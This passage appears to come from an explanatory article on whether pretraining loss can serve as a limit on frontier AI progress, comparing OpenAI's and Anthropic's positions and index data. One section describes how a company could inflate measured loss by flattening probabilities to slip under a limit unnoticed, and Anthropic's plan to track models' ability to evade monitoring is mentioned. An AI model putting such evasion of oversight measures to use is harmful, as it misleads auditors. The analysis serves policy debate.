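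Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If the newer models use fewer and longer tokens, their losses would look too high, and some of the flat stretch would be an illusion. Ord has suggested that the shape might be an artefact, and OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the bend. The change in tokens happened two years before the fall in 2026, so it can't explain that fall.

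The capabilities indices from METR and Epoch AI did not break from their trends in 2026 when OpenAI's loss did. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's index, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation for the difference. Models vary in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Progress in using those extra tokens raises benchmark scores but barely changes the loss. Both indices allow models to write at length, so they reflect both kinds of progress.

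Suppose a company's score rises by 14 points in a year, with 2 coming from better prediction and 12 from better use of long reasoning. If the next year brings 10 points from prediction and 4 from reasoning, the score again rises by 14, even though prediction is improving five times as fast. This requires progress in reasoning to slow down just as progress in prediction speeds up, which could happen if the company moved staff and computing power from one to the other. However, METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a kind of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

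Whatever the cause, the year in which OpenAI's progress sped up depends on the measure used. It was 2024 according to Epoch AI's index, although OpenAI's loss was nearly flat that year, and 2026 according to the loss, although the index kept to its earlier trend.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's curve in return for OpenAI's. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The other two, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), are that companies can shift the number by changing the training set-or test format,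 and that a limit would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The evidence for the first drawback is that loss and a capabilities index rank a set of models differently. The table combines oaoage's figures for Kaplan's article with Epoch AI's public index.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
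| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the October 2024 version of 3.5) | nearly equal | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. GPT-4o has almost the same loss as o3 but scores 22 points lower, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

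The close agreement between the indices is weaker confirmation than it seems. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and took most of its roughly 300 models from Epoch AI's public data, then added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. According to the same notes, scores on the two scales are not directly comparable. But the main differences between models are too large to be chance. Epoch AI's margins of error run from 131 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and from 144 to 149 for o3, so they don't overlap. The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is within the margin of error, while the step to 3.7 is clearer, partly because Epoch AI let Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering.

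Kaplan's examples show that loss alone doesn't measure how capable a finished model is. Pachocki didn't quite claim that it does, since he acknowledges in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss, and his limits would include other measurements. His claim that the main new abilities come from better compression is harder to reconcile with o3, which gained 22 points with almost no improvement in compression. He could reply that reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put in. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it. Even if that is right, measuring the stored knowledge doesn't show how much of it a company has learned to use.

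### Minimising a number and limiting it

Pretraining aims to minimise one number, the loss, and produces broad abilities. A model has to learn some arithmetic to predict what follows "17 × 24 =", and knowing chemistry helps it predict the end of a chemistry textbook. Pretraining is the best evidence so far that optimising a single number can raise general ability.

A language model gains broad abilities as its loss falls because its training text covers many subjects, so this breadth isn't evidence of a single inner quantity. A network trained only on records of chess games would also lower its loss, but would learn only chess. Pretraining averages errors over a mixture of subjects that someone has to choose, much as the Legg–Hutter formula averages rewards over many environments.

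Goodhart's law is a mild problem as long as developers want the loss to be low. A company can't do much better on a large, varied text its model has never seen unless the model gets better at prediction. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives. By contrast, a company can raise a capabilities index by training its models on problems that resemble the benchmarks.

A limit reverses the incentive, because a company that has promised not to go below 0.70 wants its loss to look high. Suppose it takes a model with a loss of 0.66, reduces every probability the model gives by 5 percent, and spreads the remainder evenly over all possible tokens. The measured loss rises by about 0.05, to 0.71. The most likely token stays the same, so a program that always picks it would write exactly the same answers. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says that companies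 could easily raise loss while barely harming the abilities they care about. Auditors could catch such a crude trick, but it would be harder to object if a company moved some of the code it trains on from pretraining to a later stage, since it might have other good reasons to do so.

An honest company could also keep improving its models without crossing the limit. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this effect using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold. Under a limit, companies would shift effort from pretraining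 to later training, which would reduce the slowdown. But gains from later training might run out after a few years without better base models to build on.

Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, as both Lorica and Stein-Perlman point out. When the limit was lifted, the companies could apply several years of discoveries at once. If gw is right about its cause, the sharp drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 shows how quickly loss can fall after a long flat period.

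### What each side would do instead

To address these problems, Pachocki proposes combining loss with other measurements and with shared rules for evaluating new models. Developers would agree on how to test the models they expect to train next, and on what information to publish, before anyone used those models. He has not yet said which other measurements should count, or how much.

Kaplan would give loss a smaller role. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to follow overall capability, the ability of models to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and to support outside evaluators who audit developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more specific measures:

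- how much of the company's AI research AI systems perform
- how well people oversee the actions of AI agents
- how the company divides its computing power among different uses

AI's share of the research is the measure closest to the process Good described, in which machines design better machines. Tracking it could reveal that process even if nobody agreed on how intelligent the machines were.

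Both proposals are better than a limit on one number, but both still require a decision about what happens when a model crosses one limit and not the other. Suppose companies had agreed in 2025 not to go below a loss of 0.89 or above 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 would have broken only the loss limit, and o3 only the index limit. A rule that applies when a model crosses either limit would have stopped both models, while a rule that applies only when a model crosses both would have stopped neither. The stricter rule leaves less room for shifting effort from one kind of training to another, but it also gives companies a reason to disguise two numbers instead of one.

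Some critics would restrict computing power or training instead of capabilities. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power, followed by mandatory delays before companies deploy new models. Davidmanheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules. Computing power has real units, and it is harder to hide a building full of chips than to raise a loss by 0.05. But methods improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better guide than computing power alone, but doubts that it is exactly the right one.
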